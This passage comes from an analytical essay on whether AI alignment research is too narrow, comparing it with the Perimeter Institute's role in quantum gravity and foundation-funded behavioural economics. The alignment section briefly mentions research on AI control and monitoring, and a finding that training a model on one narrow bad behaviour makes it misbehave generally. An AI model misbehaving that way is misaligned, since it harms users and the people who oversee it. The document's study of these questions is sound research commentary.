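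The Shallow Review gives some idea of later changes, although it covers the whole field. Control, absent from the company papers, had 22 entries in 2025, and Google DeepMind's safety plan now includes monitoring and access limits. Multi-agent work has grown from nothing to 24 entries on theory and tools for aligning several AIs. Safety by design is still a tiny area. The labs therefore seem to have widened their range of topics since 2024, mostly towards methods that can be tried on existing models.

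OpenAI describes similar priorities. Much of its internal alignment effort goes into methods that can scale with its models, and it relies on releasing models gradually to expose problems early. This plan favours research that produces something usable with each new model and has no obvious place for a theory that might take ten years to develop.

### Safety and ethics

These counts mostly leave out AI ethics, the study of bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the safety and ethics communities are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched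 both.

They then looked at who had written papers with whom. They chose co-authorship over citation because people cite work for many reasons, whereas writing a paper together is real collaboration. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of links joined two people from the same community. If the same authors had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. More than 85 per cent of the links between the two communities depend on just 5 per cent of the papers.

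The 83.1 per cent figure is consistent with the percentages that Roytburg and Miller give for each community only if it leaves out authors whose papers matched both sets of keywords, who make up 51 per cent of the authors in the network. The figure therefore describes a gap between specialists, and many regular authors are not specialists in this sense. This doesn't mean that half the field does both kinds of research, because one stray keyword is enough to put an author in the mixed group.

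Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to share research programmes and conferences. Jha and colleagues, who distinguished the three aims called alignment, propose almost the reverse, with separate conferences and reviewer pools for each aim. In Zollman's terms, shared conferences would spread good results faster, while separate ones would protect an unpopular approach from early rejection by people with different aims.

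### The case that the field is too narrow

Resolution's founders attribute the narrowness they see at the labs to the pull of urgent work. A researcher may join a lab on the promise of pursuing a different approach, they say, and then find it hard to resist working on the next few models. They expect the same pull inside their own organisation. They also call most of the labs' methods reactive, meaning that the methods work but give little insight into when they will stop working. Irving knows these methods well, having helped to develop training from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind. Tom Reed, introducing a 2026 interview with Irving, writes that the leading companies all have "broadly similar plans".

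Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) gives a longer history, much of it first-hand, as Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. It begins with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued in the 2010s that people might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano called this "prosaic" AI and wanted researchers to work out how to align it. Ngo thinks the prediction has come true, but that the research strategy based on it ruled out a good option.

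Christiano contrasted prosaic alignment with attempts to understand intelligence. Ngo thinks that both Christiano and his main opponents, the theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumed such understanding would mostly help somebody design an AI from scratch. Neither side paid much attention to the possibility that companies would build AI by scaling up neural networks and that a theory of intelligence would then help to align it. Ngo now hopes for roughly this kind of help from agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are.

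Around 2018, the labs had several ideas, including debate, for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The engineering that followed was mostly training language models on human feedback, and Ngo thinks a company interested only in more capable models would have done little differently. This training was commercially valuable, and OpenAI used it to produce a model whose answers people preferred to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Like acid treatment for ulcers, it may have crowded out other approaches because it was useful.

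Ngo's history is a participant's memoir, and much of it rests on his impressions of colleagues' motives. His main complaint is that alignment researchers sped up AI and failed to hold one another to account. He treats narrowness mainly as a consequence of this. He argues persuasively that framing a problem one way can lead people to drop an option nobody has refuted, but he doesn't try to measure how much of the field adopted the framing.

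In spring 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that its agendas covered the plausible approaches well. More than 55 per cent wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary. Yet respondents found evaluations and interpretability the most promising areas and theory the least.

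Kitcher's model shows why these answers are compatible. The respondents also predicted one another's rankings accurately. They seem to know which areas are popular, so ignorance of this does not explain the crowding.

AE Studio itself works on neglected approaches, so it has a stake in this result. It recruited respondents through an online forum. Most were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more. Still, a more established group had similar preferences. The 53 experts who rated 105 research areas for *Expert Survey* (2025) put forecasting of AI capabilities first, and six of their top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Research on interactions between AI systems also ranked high, although the labs had published little of it.

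The scoring partly explains why theory did badly. *Expert Survey* multiplied an area's importance by its tractability, each rated out of five. An area rated 5 for importance but 2 for tractability, because nobody knows how to approach it, scores 10, while an area rated 3.5 for both scores 12.25. This is a sensible way to choose the next project, but if every funder used it, important problems without an obvious starting point would continue to lack one.

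### What defenders reply

People who think the field is in reasonable shape can point to the range of topics in Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which include evaluations, loss of control, system design and verification. It records what its contributors want done, so it is weaker evidence than a list of papers. But the papers also show that new topics can grow quickly. Researchers discovered that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful advice on a single subject, can make it misbehave generally. The Shallow Review has 17 entries on this from a single year.

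Some research directions may be neglected for good reason. Interpretability researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to name. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested them on practical tasks, published the poor results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Because the team moved in response to evidence, this was not premature convergence. Work on the approach continued, and sparse coding, the wider family that includes these tools, was still the largest interpretability agenda in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, with 44 entries.

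The decline of agent foundations is harder to judge. One of its early contributors replied to Ngo that it has little connection with the AI systems companies are now building, and is best seen as an enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. Another critic doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence has simple laws. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. Others pointed out that very few people have ever tried to find such laws. With ten entries in a year, agent foundations would have little to show whether it was a dead end or just short of people, so its thin record doesn't tell us which it is. Resolution has since started an agent foundations team, which will study concepts, trust and the basis of game theory, according to *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. In that announcement, the team doubts that this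 work will help if superintelligence arrives soon.

Defenders can also say that the shift to experiments came when it did because capable language models finally gave researchers something to experiment on. Before then, researchers could only reason about what such systems might do. One reader of Ngo's history compared alignment researchers with the scientists who worked out thermodynamics after engineers had built steam engines. Another objected that James Watt's improved engine drew on Joseph Black's earlier discoveries about heat. The objection is fair, but Black was an experimenter, so his example supports doing both kinds of research more than it supports pure theory. The timing argument explains why experimental work grew, but not why other research has stayed so small while the field has roughly doubled in size.

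A few researchers go further and think today's methods may be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment makes no further progress. If they are right, narrowness does little harm. But Transformer's article holds that alignment isn't solved, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), though fairly hopeful itself, guesses that the work is only 10 to 20 per cent done.

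That essay attributes its author's growing hope mainly to the properties of language models and the progress in aligning them. These are good reasons for optimism about language models, but much weaker ones for optimism about systems built in some other way. A broader field would insure against the possibility that such systems are built.

### Different topics, shared assumptions

Alignment research as a whole is not especially narrow in its topics. The labs' work was narrow in 2024 but has probably broadened since, and UK AISI's grants to 60 outside projects should add variety. A few topics get most of the work, but this is also true in most sciences, as the research on genes showed.

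The evidence for shared assumptions is stronger. Interpretability, with 26 per cent of the Shallow Review's entries, depends directly on AI continuing to consist of neural networks that researchers can examine internally. Adding work on shaping models, testing them and using them to supervise one another brings the total to 82 per cent. Some of this work would survive a change of paradigm, since a test for deception might work on any system that can answer questions. If all 82 per cent did depend on the current paradigm and the rest did not, the effective number of assumptions would be 1.4. One agenda in the review starts from the possibility that future AI will use a different paradigm to which today's tools would not transfer. That agenda has seven entries, less than 1 per cent of the total.

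The data also support Singer and Garzino Demo's claim, which they made without a count, that most alignment research is about a single system. The 24 entries on aligning several AIs make up 3 per cent of the total. Other agendas touch on the subject, but the whole heading that contains them accounts for only 8 per cent.

Whether a few employers dominate the field depends on what counts as alignment. No organisation employs more than about 8 per cent of the 620 staff in a count that excludes iterative alignment. If the 500 or more people who do iterative alignment are included, at least 45 per cent of the field works for a handful of companies. They should be included if alignment means making a model do its task reliably, but someone who thinks it means preventing a takeover may feel that most of them are simply improving a product.

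## Did the Perimeter Institute loosen string theory's hold on fundamental physics?

Physicists have two very successful theories that don't fit together: quantum mechanics, which describes particles and the forces between them, and general relativity, which describes gravity as the bending of space and time. String theory has long been the most popular candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine the two. Its critics say it also came to dominate hiring and grants, leaving too little room for other approaches. In 1999 a Canadian businessman founded the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, one of the closest precedents for alignment's new institutes. It employed string theorists and their rivals in the same building.

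### String theory and its rivals

In string theory, the smallest constituents of matter are vibrating strands and loops instead of points. The vibrations of an open strand could produce the properties of all known particles, and a closed loop would behave as a graviton, the hypothetical quantum unit of gravity. The mathematics requires ten dimensions, so string theorists suppose that six are curled up too tightly to notice. Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, explains that the theory is so hard to test because strings are probably too small ever to detect and the extra dimensions can curl up in at least $10^{500}$ ways, each of which would give a universe with different properties.

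Physicists took up string theory because its calculations kept working for no obvious reason. In 1984 John Schwarz and Michael Green found that the terms that would have made it inconsistent cancelled out. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa built a model of a black hole from the theory's ingredients and counted the ways of arranging them. This gave them the same formula for a black hole's entropy (roughly, how many internal arrangements it could have) that Stephen Hawking and Jacob Bekenstein had derived from thermodynamics in the 1970s.

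The best-known rival is loop quantum gravity, in which area and volume come in smallest possible units. Loop theorists want a quantum theory of gravity, while string theorists also hope to unify all known fundamental physics, as the review *Loop Quantum Gravity* explains. Smaller groups work on other ideas, such as causal sets, in which spacetime consists of separate points linked only by cause and effect.

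Carlo Rovelli and Lee Smolin were among the founders of loop quantum gravity. Shortly before Perimeter opened, *Strings, loops and others* (Rovelli, 1997) compared loop quantum gravity with string theory. String theorists could describe the world well at low energies but had trouble describing spacetime at the smallest scales, and loop theorists had the opposite problem. Rovelli's main objection to string theory was that its calculations usually have strings moving through a fixed spacetime, whereas in general relativity spacetime changes. He still called string theory "without doubt, the leading and most promising candidate", though no approach had any experimental support.

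Rovelli also counted the quantum gravity papers that physicists posted online in an average month and found 69 on string theory, 25 on loop quantum gravity and 29 on everything else. String theory's share was 56 per cent, and the effective number of approaches was 2.7. Research was concentrated, but loop quantum gravity already had a substantial literature before Perimeter existed.

### Did string theory lead on merit?

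Smolin made the best-known case against string theory's dominance in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006). He argued that hiring and grants favoured string theorists, so a young physicist who worked on anything else was taking a serious risk. In the blog essay *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* (2024), the physicist 4gravitons writes that Smolin accuses string theorists of having "strong-armed their way into academic dominance".

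String theorists reply that they led on merit, since no rival theory allowed such detailed calculations. According to 4gravitons, most physicists also have a serious objection to each rival, such as a conflict with relativity. The commonly repeated versions of these objections are usually wrong, and people who work on the rival theories feel unfairly treated. But in 4gravitons' view, many of them are simplified versions of correct objections that the rivals cannot answer well.

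Both sides could be right. In Kitcher's model, a field does best when some researchers work on the less promising approach, even if the other is twice as promising. Rovelli could therefore admire string theory and want more people working on loop quantum gravity without contradicting himself.

Recent calculations have strengthened the case for string theory on its merits. In a method called bootstrapping, physicists list general principles that a theory should obey, then work out which theories obey them all. In January 2026, Wolchover reports, Henriette Elvang and two collaborators started from a quantum field theory, the standard kind of theory in particle physics. They gave it the greatest possible supersymmetry, a symmetry that links particles with different spins. At high energies, the only formula that met their assumptions came from string theory.

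The result is an approximation, and nature doesn't display this much symmetry. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival approach called asymptotic safety, questions another assumption behind such calculations, that particles at very short distances still collide in a flat spacetime. Rovelli raised a similar objection in 1997. Nobody has found a way to test the assumption in the nearly thirty years since, which is a good reason to have some physicists who accept it and others who don't.

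### How Perimeter was built

Mike Lazaridis, who founded the company that made the BlackBerry, became fascinated by quantum physics when he took an evening course as an engineering student. In late 1999 he received a letter from Howard Burton, who had a doctorate in physics and a master's degree in philosophy and wanted a job at his company. Lazaridis instead asked him to plan a physics institute, then made him its first director. According to Perimeter Institute's own history, Lazaridis initially gave more than C$100 million, a third of his wealth at the time. Inside Philanthropy's *The Mix of Private and Public Funds That Built a Physics Powerhouse* reports that two of his colleagues gave C$10 million each.

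Lazaridis wanted somebody to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics and did not set out to weaken string theory. Perimeter planned to pursue orthodox and unorthodox approaches side by side. In Perimeter Institute's account of its early years, Rovelli calls Smolin "the ideological force" behind the institute, but Robert Myers, a string theorist, was among the first to commit to it.

The first nine scientists were three string theorists (Myers and two postdocs), four people working on other approaches to quantum gravity (Smolin, Fotini Markopoulou and two postdocs), and two specialists in quantum information, the study of how quantum systems store and process information. The eight scientific advisers were also mixed. They included Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, Chris Isham, who had helped develop the ideas behind loop quantum gravity, and Roger Penrose, who had invented an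 approach of his own.

Later hires kept the balance. Lucien Hardy came from Oxford to work on quantum foundations, Daniel Gottesman from Microsoft to work on quantum information, and Thomas Thiemann from Germany to work on quantum gravity. Two more string theorists, Jaume Gomis and Freddy Cachazo, arrived around 2004 and 2005, and Laurent Freidel, a quantum gravity researcher, joined the faculty in 2006. By 2011 Perimeter had 14 faculty members and 43 postdocs, according to KPMG's *Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics Performance Audit* (2011). It now has 25 faculty members and 70 postdocs. Its directors since Burton have been Neil Turok, a cosmologist; Myers, one of the institute's founding string theorists, who took over in 2019; and now Marcela Carena, a particle physicist.

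Private money built Perimeter, but governments soon supplied most of the new money. These are the sums it had received by 2016, in millions of Canadian dollars, from KPMG's *The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics Final Evaluation Report* (2016):

| Source | Up to 2011 | 2012 to 2016 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 214.4 | 16.2 | 230.6 |
| Federal government | 89.4 | 49.6 | 139.0 |
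| Ontario | 83.1 | 43.5 | 126.6 |
| All sources | 386.8 | 109.4 | 496.2 |

Donations made up C$223.5 million of the private total, and foundations and corporate sponsors gave the rest. The private share of new money fell from 55 per cent in the first period to 15 per cent in the second. The federal government required regular evaluations in return for its support but did not manage the research.

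### What the evaluators measured

For the 2016 evaluation, KPMG interviewed eight of Perimeter's nine scientific advisers and sent questionnaires to researchers, trainees, partner universities, teachers and the public. Of the 296 researchers, 85 replied. The advisers rated the scientific importance of work in their own specialities at an average of 4.7 out of 5, and 94 per cent of the researchers who replied thought Perimeter did a great deal to support cutting-edge research. Perimeter's scientists had published more than 3,460 papers, with over 115,000 citations.

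The citations suggest that other scientists found the papers useful, but the ratings came mostly from people who worked for Perimeter, advised it or collaborated with it. The next evaluation, *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017), added little independent evidence. KPMG conducted this one too, for ISED, the federal department that funded Perimeter. It reused its results from the year before and interviewed seven more people: three Perimeter managers, two members of Perimeter's board and two ISED officials. John Reid, a managing partner at KPMG, had sat on Perimeter's founding board.

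None of the evaluators' main questions was about the diversity of approaches in physics. KPMG came closest when it asked researchers how their ties to Perimeter had affected their work, including its novelty and its mix of fields. Depending on the item, half to two-thirds reported an improvement, and about a third reported no change. This is some evidence that Perimeter made these researchers more adventurous, but the new work they tried may not have been in neglected areas.

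ISED's *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021) found that Perimeter's research was unusually broad, but it measured breadth by the number of subjects, which had grown from six in 2011 to nine. An institute could cover nine subjects and take only one approach to each. The evaluators studied four subjects more closely: cosmology, strong gravity, quantum matter and quantum information. They left out strings, quantum gravity and quantum foundations, where they would have learned most about competing approaches. They acknowledged that many interviewees had a stake in the result, and that progress made with outside collaborators was hard to credit to any one organisation.

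### A home for quantum foundations

Perimeter's clearest success with neglected work was in quantum foundations. Researchers in this field ask why quantum mechanics works as it does and what it implies about reality, for example whether a particle has definite properties before anyone measures it. Around 2000, universities hired few young physicists to study such questions. Robert Spekkens, who had just finished a doctorate in Toronto, had done some work in quantum information in the hope that it would keep him employed. Perimeter gave him a postdoctoral post and, after three years at Cambridge, a faculty job in 2008. He says in the institute's history that his career might well have gone differently without Perimeter.

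Hardy's case is less clear, because he already had a long-term fellowship at Oxford and no intention of leaving when Perimeter approached him. He would probably have studied the same questions without Perimeter, but bringing him together with others may have made all of them more productive. Most comparable institutes treat quantum foundations as part of quantum information, but Perimeter gave it a separate group. This resembles Kitcher's remedy for an approach that needs several people before it produces much.

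The reputation of quantum foundations has since improved. Advisers told KPMG that people had until fairly recently seen the field as something of a career "dead end", and that the decision to separate it now looked prescient. They partly credited successful experiments in quantum information with the change. Interest in quantum computers was growing anyway, and Lazaridis helped pay for the Institute for Quantum Computing nearby. Perimeter may have helped foundations researchers benefit from this growth, but the evaluators had no comparison that could separate its effect from that of the experiments.

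Perimeter's initial mix of researchers was less unusual in quantum gravity. Four of its first seven researchers on the subject (57 per cent) worked outside string theory, when such work already made up 44 per cent of the papers in Rovelli's count. Perimeter has also become a major centre for string theory. International interviewees told the evaluators for ISED that it was a global expert in "quantum fields and strings", and Perimeter physicist Pedro Vieira co-wrote one of the first papers to bootstrap part of string theory.

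Anyone who thinks string theory already had too many people would consider this money badly spent. But an institute that employed only dissenters would have had fewer people to find mistakes in their work. Still, sharing a building does not guarantee that the two groups understand each other. A first-hand account on 4gravitons describes a talk at Perimeter where string theorists wanted to learn from specialists in another area, but the discussion got stuck on how they were using the word "dimension".

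### Who got the university jobs?

University hiring is the best available evidence on whether the rest of physics changed. Erich Poppitz, a physicist in Toronto, classified first faculty appointments in theoretical particle physics in the United States and Canada, using a website where physicists report who has got which job. The forum thread *Sociology of Physics* gives these figures, based partly on his work:

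| Period | Theory hires per year | String theory hires per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2011–2012 | 11.5 | 1 | 9% |

Poppitz had to judge for himself who counted as a string theorist, and the yearly numbers are small, but neither easily explains such a large fall. The share then varied between about a tenth and a quarter up to 2017, according to 4gravitons.

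String theory's rivals in quantum gravity do not seem to have got these jobs. *Latest from the Rumor Mill* (Woit, 2012) describes a market that had been split roughly equally around 2002 between string theory and phenomenology, in which physicists build models that experiments can test. Peter Woit, a mathematician and one of string theory's best-known critics, had reason to welcome any gains by its rivals. Instead, his post *Particle Theory Job Market* reports that phenomenologists took seven of the nine high-energy theory posts in 2009. *Dark Matters* reports that six of the first seven offers in the 2010 season went to people working on dark matter. He concluded that departments still hired only in a few fashionable areas, and that a physicist outside the "narrow mainstream" had no chance of a permanent job in the United States.

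That is probably too strong. The website also covers particle theory, while many loop theorists belong to relativity groups, so it could miss some of their appointments. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that universities copied Perimeter by hiring the same kind of people.

If Woit is roughly right, Perimeter's jobs mattered a great deal to such small fields. By 2008 the institute had given faculty posts to at least six people in quantum foundations or in approaches to quantum gravity other than string theory. A few researchers with secure jobs can keep an approach alive by supporting students and postdocs, even if no other employer hires people who work on it.

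### What else changed string theory's position?

The decline in string theory hiring began too early for Perimeter to be a likely cause. String theorists' share of the jobs had already fallen to a third in 2002–2004, when Perimeter had only a handful of faculty. Smolin's book came out later, as did the results of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that began its main programme of collisions in 2010. Many theorists had hoped the collider would find the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts. Its failure to find them may have kept demand for string theorists low but can't have started the decline.

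4gravitons has a simpler explanation. Exciting results in the late 1990s produced a boom in string theory jobs. That boom ended, and later hiring booms tended to follow experiments, such as those on neutrinos. Departments may also have wanted phenomenologists ready for the collider's first data. The bad economy after 2008 reduced the total number of jobs, but that doesn't explain why string theory's share of them also fell.

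Job titles may also understate string theorists' influence. According to 4gravitons, most talks at the main string theory conference no longer use anything unique to strings, but people who made their reputations in string theory remain widely respected after moving to other subjects. Their interests shape other physicists' research, and their students find work more easily. 4gravitons calls this environment "string friendliness" and points out that a ban on hiring string theorists would not remove it. Physicists also have practical reasons to stay on good terms with string theory, because its mathematical tools had spread to many other areas by 2016 (Quanta Magazine).

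Perimeter's director, Turok, publicly joined the critics in 2013. He told new master's students that physics was in a "very deep crisis" because neither the collider nor the Planck space telescope had found significant evidence of anything beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of particles. He called it "the ultimate catastrophe" that theorists were so confused and seemed to have no predictions. Johnston reports in *Perimeter Institute welcome speech reignites the string wars* that Woit found the speech "great to hear", while the blogger Luboš Motl called it an "anti-physics tirade" and wrote a 4,000-word rebuttal. Both men's opinions were already well known, so their reactions are poor evidence that Turok changed anyone's mind. Turok also said that nature had turned out to be simpler than models including loop quantum gravity, so he was criticizing some of Perimeter's dissenters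 too.

Physicists are now divided over quantum gravity. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper et al., 2026) asked 1,675 people, mostly reached through a magazine of the American Physical Society, to name the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. String theory got 18.9 per cent, five other quantum approaches got 23.1 per cent between them, and 17.7 per cent thought that gravity is not quantum. The largest group, 28.7 per cent, had no opinion. The smaller *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) polled scientists at a specialist conference. String theory got 21 per cent, and asymptotic safety came second, ahead of loop quantum gravity.

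Anyone could answer the larger survey online, and Niayesh Afshordi works partly at Perimeter. The survey also can't show a change since 1999 without an earlier one to compare it with. Wolchover's impression is that the typical high-energy theorist in a prestigious department still thinks string theory has a good chance of being at least partly correct. Theorists in these departments train many of the next generation of physicists, so their opinions may matter more than an average of everyone's.

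A count of recent papers would be better evidence than opinions, but changes in posting habits could distort it. *A scientometric study of General Relativity and Quantum Cosmology* (2015) attributes the growth of one online archive between 2000 and 2012 to more authors posting their papers there. Loop theorists mostly used that archive and string theorists mostly used another, so the loop theorists' share of the count could rise without a change in their share of the research.

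### Did better physics follow?

Physicists still have no accepted theory of quantum gravity, so nobody can say whether employing more researchers who work on alternatives to string theory has brought one closer. The lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence against Perimeter, because a field can spread its researchers sensibly across several approaches and still find that none works, or that the experiments needed to choose between them are not feasible.

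The successes that advisers described to KPMG were in other subjects. They praised Perimeter for its work in quantum foundations and for separating the study of strong gravity, which includes black holes, from cosmology. This separation left it well placed when the LIGO observatory first detected gravitational waves in 2015. But the advisers were judging with hindsight, and an institute that backs nine subjects has a good chance of backing one that suddenly becomes important.

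Comparing the later work of Perimeter's job applicants could be a better test. In 2010 the institute received 511 applications for postdoctoral posts and made 24 offers, and nine people accepted. A researcher could compare what those nine went on to study with the later work of the 15 who declined, or of the candidates who narrowly missed an offer. If the nine stayed with unfashionable subjects more often, Perimeter probably helped to keep them there. The comparison with near misses would be hard to make now, because Perimeter kept few records of how it chose. KPMG checked the files on seven postdoctoral appointments from 2009 and 2010 and found evidence of the committee's discussion for only two.

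## Did separately funded programmes change what economists study?

The Perimeter Institute gave dissenting physicists secure jobs, but few other employers seem to have followed its example. In economics, three programmes with outside funding tried to change what the whole profession worked on. All three challenged neoclassical theory, which assumes that people know what they want and choose the best available way to get it. Economists then work out which prices would make everyone's choices compatible, a state called equilibrium.

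The Alfred P. Sloan and Russell Sage foundations backed researchers who thought this theory was wrong about individuals. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico thought it was also wrong about economies, which they believed keep changing and may never reach equilibrium. The financier George Soros founded the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) because he thought economists had put too much faith in markets before the 2008 financial crisis.

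### Economists who were willing to listen

Eric Wanner had taught psychology and edited books on cognitive science before he joined the Sloan Foundation in 1982. He wanted to bring psychology into economics, and he asked Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who had found that people depart from rational choice in predictable ways, how a foundation could help. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, Kahneman replied that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on such a project. He also thought it futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and told Wanner to look for economists who were "willing to be influenced".

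Sloan's first grant, in 1983, let the economist Richard Thaler spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver. Thaler had been collecting stories about people who did not behave as economic theory predicted. In 1986 Wanner became president of Russell Sage, a smaller foundation, and continued the programme there. Sloan stopped contributing in 1989. By 2011 Russell Sage had spent $8.3 million on behavioural economics, or about $330,000 a year. Heukelom (2012), in *A Sense of Mission*, concludes that the money mattered less than the shared purpose that Wanner's careful management encouraged in a small group. He adds that American foundations often worked this way, choosing a few scientists and supporting them until they succeeded.

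According to *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022), Sloan originally meant to support two kinds of behavioural economics. One followed Herbert Simon, who had rejected the standard theory of choice entirely and argued that people look for an option that is good enough. The other followed Kahneman and Tversky, who kept the standard theory as an account of what a rational person would do and measured how real people departed from it. By 1985 Kahneman and Tversky's approach dominated the programme. Wanner's choice to fund a few people therefore helped one neglected approach into economics but did little for an older one.

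In the same year, Wanner, Kahneman and Thaler decided to concentrate on finance. Economists regarded financial markets as the most efficient, so irrational behaviour would be hardest to dismiss if it showed up there. Finance was also practical to study because believers in efficient markets had already built large databases of share prices and models of how much an investor should earn for taking a given risk. A behavioural economist could use the same data and models to look for shares that predictably earned more than their risk justified. Thaler wrote about one such pattern, unusually high returns in January.

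Sceptics could run these tests themselves. In Bhide's *Richard Thaler & Co*, a regular visitor to behavioural finance workshops in the 1990s recalls many arguments over whether the extra returns were simply a fair reward for extra risk. Nobody could settle this, because economists disagree about what should count as risk, but financial economists on both sides knew how to argue about it.

Economists did not welcome the newcomers' work at first. Wanner remembered a 1986 conference at the University of Chicago where finance economists were "out to kill" it and some papers simply ridiculed it.

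### Into the leading departments

The behavioural economists mostly sent their work to general economics journals. Neither Kahneman nor Thaler published in the specialist *Journal of Behavioral Economics*. Between 1987 and 1991 Thaler wrote 14 columns called "Anomalies" for the widely read *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, each about something that standard theory failed to explain. From 1991 Russell Sage paid for workshops at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a central institution of American economics. Thaler and Robert Shiller of Yale organised the first. Bhide reports that rising stars such as Harvard's Andrei Shleifer took part, and that leading journals often published the papers later.

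In 1992 Russell Sage's trustees cut the budget and handed the programme to a round table of behavioural economists, who were to develop the field's uses for social policy as they saw fit. Two years later, at Kahneman's suggestion, the foundation started a two-week summer school for about 30 advanced graduate students and junior faculty. Most could not have learned the subject in their own departments, and they returned there afterwards.

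Some soon held top posts in the profession. David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan went to Harvard and Terrance Odean to Berkeley. Laibson has led the summer school since 2004 with Matthew Rabin, who is now also at Harvard. Thaler moved from Rochester to Cornell and then to Chicago, the university most closely associated with the theory of efficient markets.

The programme has stayed cheap. Russell Sage Foundation's *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute* gives the latest school's grant as $199,998, about $6,700 a student, and the foundation's *Small Awards in Behavioral Economics* (2017) offered researchers up to $7,500 each. Colin Camerer, an economist who joined the programme early in his career, called it "dollar for dollar" the best investment any foundation had made in social science. The foundation says that most leaders of the field attended one of its summer schools. This is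 limited evidence of the schools' influence, because they select advanced students who already want a career in the subject, and some of them would have become leaders anyway.

By most measures economics did change. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in 2002 and Thaler in 2017, and the standard list of economics subject codes added one for behavioural economics in 2008. The approach also spread abroad. Americans without European co-authors wrote about 75 per cent of its papers in the 1980s, but 30 per cent by the end of the 2010s. Yet NOMIS Foundation's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior* describes the revolution as incomplete, with little effect on macroeconomics and less space in core courses than the size of behavioural economics would justify. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, rejects the idea that the approach was a paradigm-shifting revolution.

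### Would it have happened anyway?

Much of the important work came before the first grant. Kahneman and Tversky published their theory of how people choose between risks in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, in 1979. That same year, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain away another finding from psychology, known as preference reversal, in which people chose one gamble over another, then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Grether and Plott considered 13 possible explanations, including that the experimenters were psychologists, who had a reputation for deceiving their subjects, and that the subjects had no money at stake. They dealt with both problems and still found the reversals.

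At least a few economists were therefore taking the evidence seriously without help from Wanner. The foundations' contribution is easier to judge by comparison with the older behavioural economists, who never had a similar programme of training and introductions. The older group had its own journal from 1972 and a society from 1982, with Simon and Thaler among its many founders. It drew on sociology and several unorthodox schools of economics, and its members published mostly in specialist journals. The society lapsed in 1988 and was revived four years later. Behavioural economists today rarely cite its members' work.

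This is the closest thing to a control group in the three cases, but the two groups differed in more than their funding. The newer economists used the kind of mathematical models the profession liked. They also arrived when several established theories were in trouble and economists were becoming more interested in data, whereas Simon had made his criticisms when confidence was growing. The foundations probably sped up the change and helped decide which version of behavioural economics the profession adopted, but they are less likely to have created economists' interest in psychology.

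Economists now describe more accurately how people choose, but the practical results are more doubtful. Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to decide, and by 2017 the OECD had counted 202 institutions applying behavioural ideas to public policy. But Svorenčík and Truc cite a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. They think the effects vary widely between settings. George Loewenstein, another early member of the programme, now regrets that attention to individual behaviour has distracted governments from changing the systems in which people act.

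### Visitors to Santa Fe

George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos, and other senior scientists founded the Santa Fe Institute in 1984 for research across disciplines. Its economics programme began when John Reed, the head of Citicorp, offered to pay for a new kind of economics. He was annoyed that his economists had failed to predict the Latin American debt crisis. Mealy, Bednar and colleagues recall in *Introduction* that ten economists and ten natural scientists met at the institute for ten days in September 1987.

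Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate and leading mainstream economist, chose the economists for the meeting. Only one of them, Brian Arthur, came from outside the mainstream, according to *The Santa Fe Perspective on Economics* (Fontana 2009). The physicist Philip Anderson, who chaired the meeting with Arrow, listened to the economists describe their assumptions and asked, "And you guys really believe that?" Arrow hoped the new methods would help where standard theory failed, but did not expect them to replace it.

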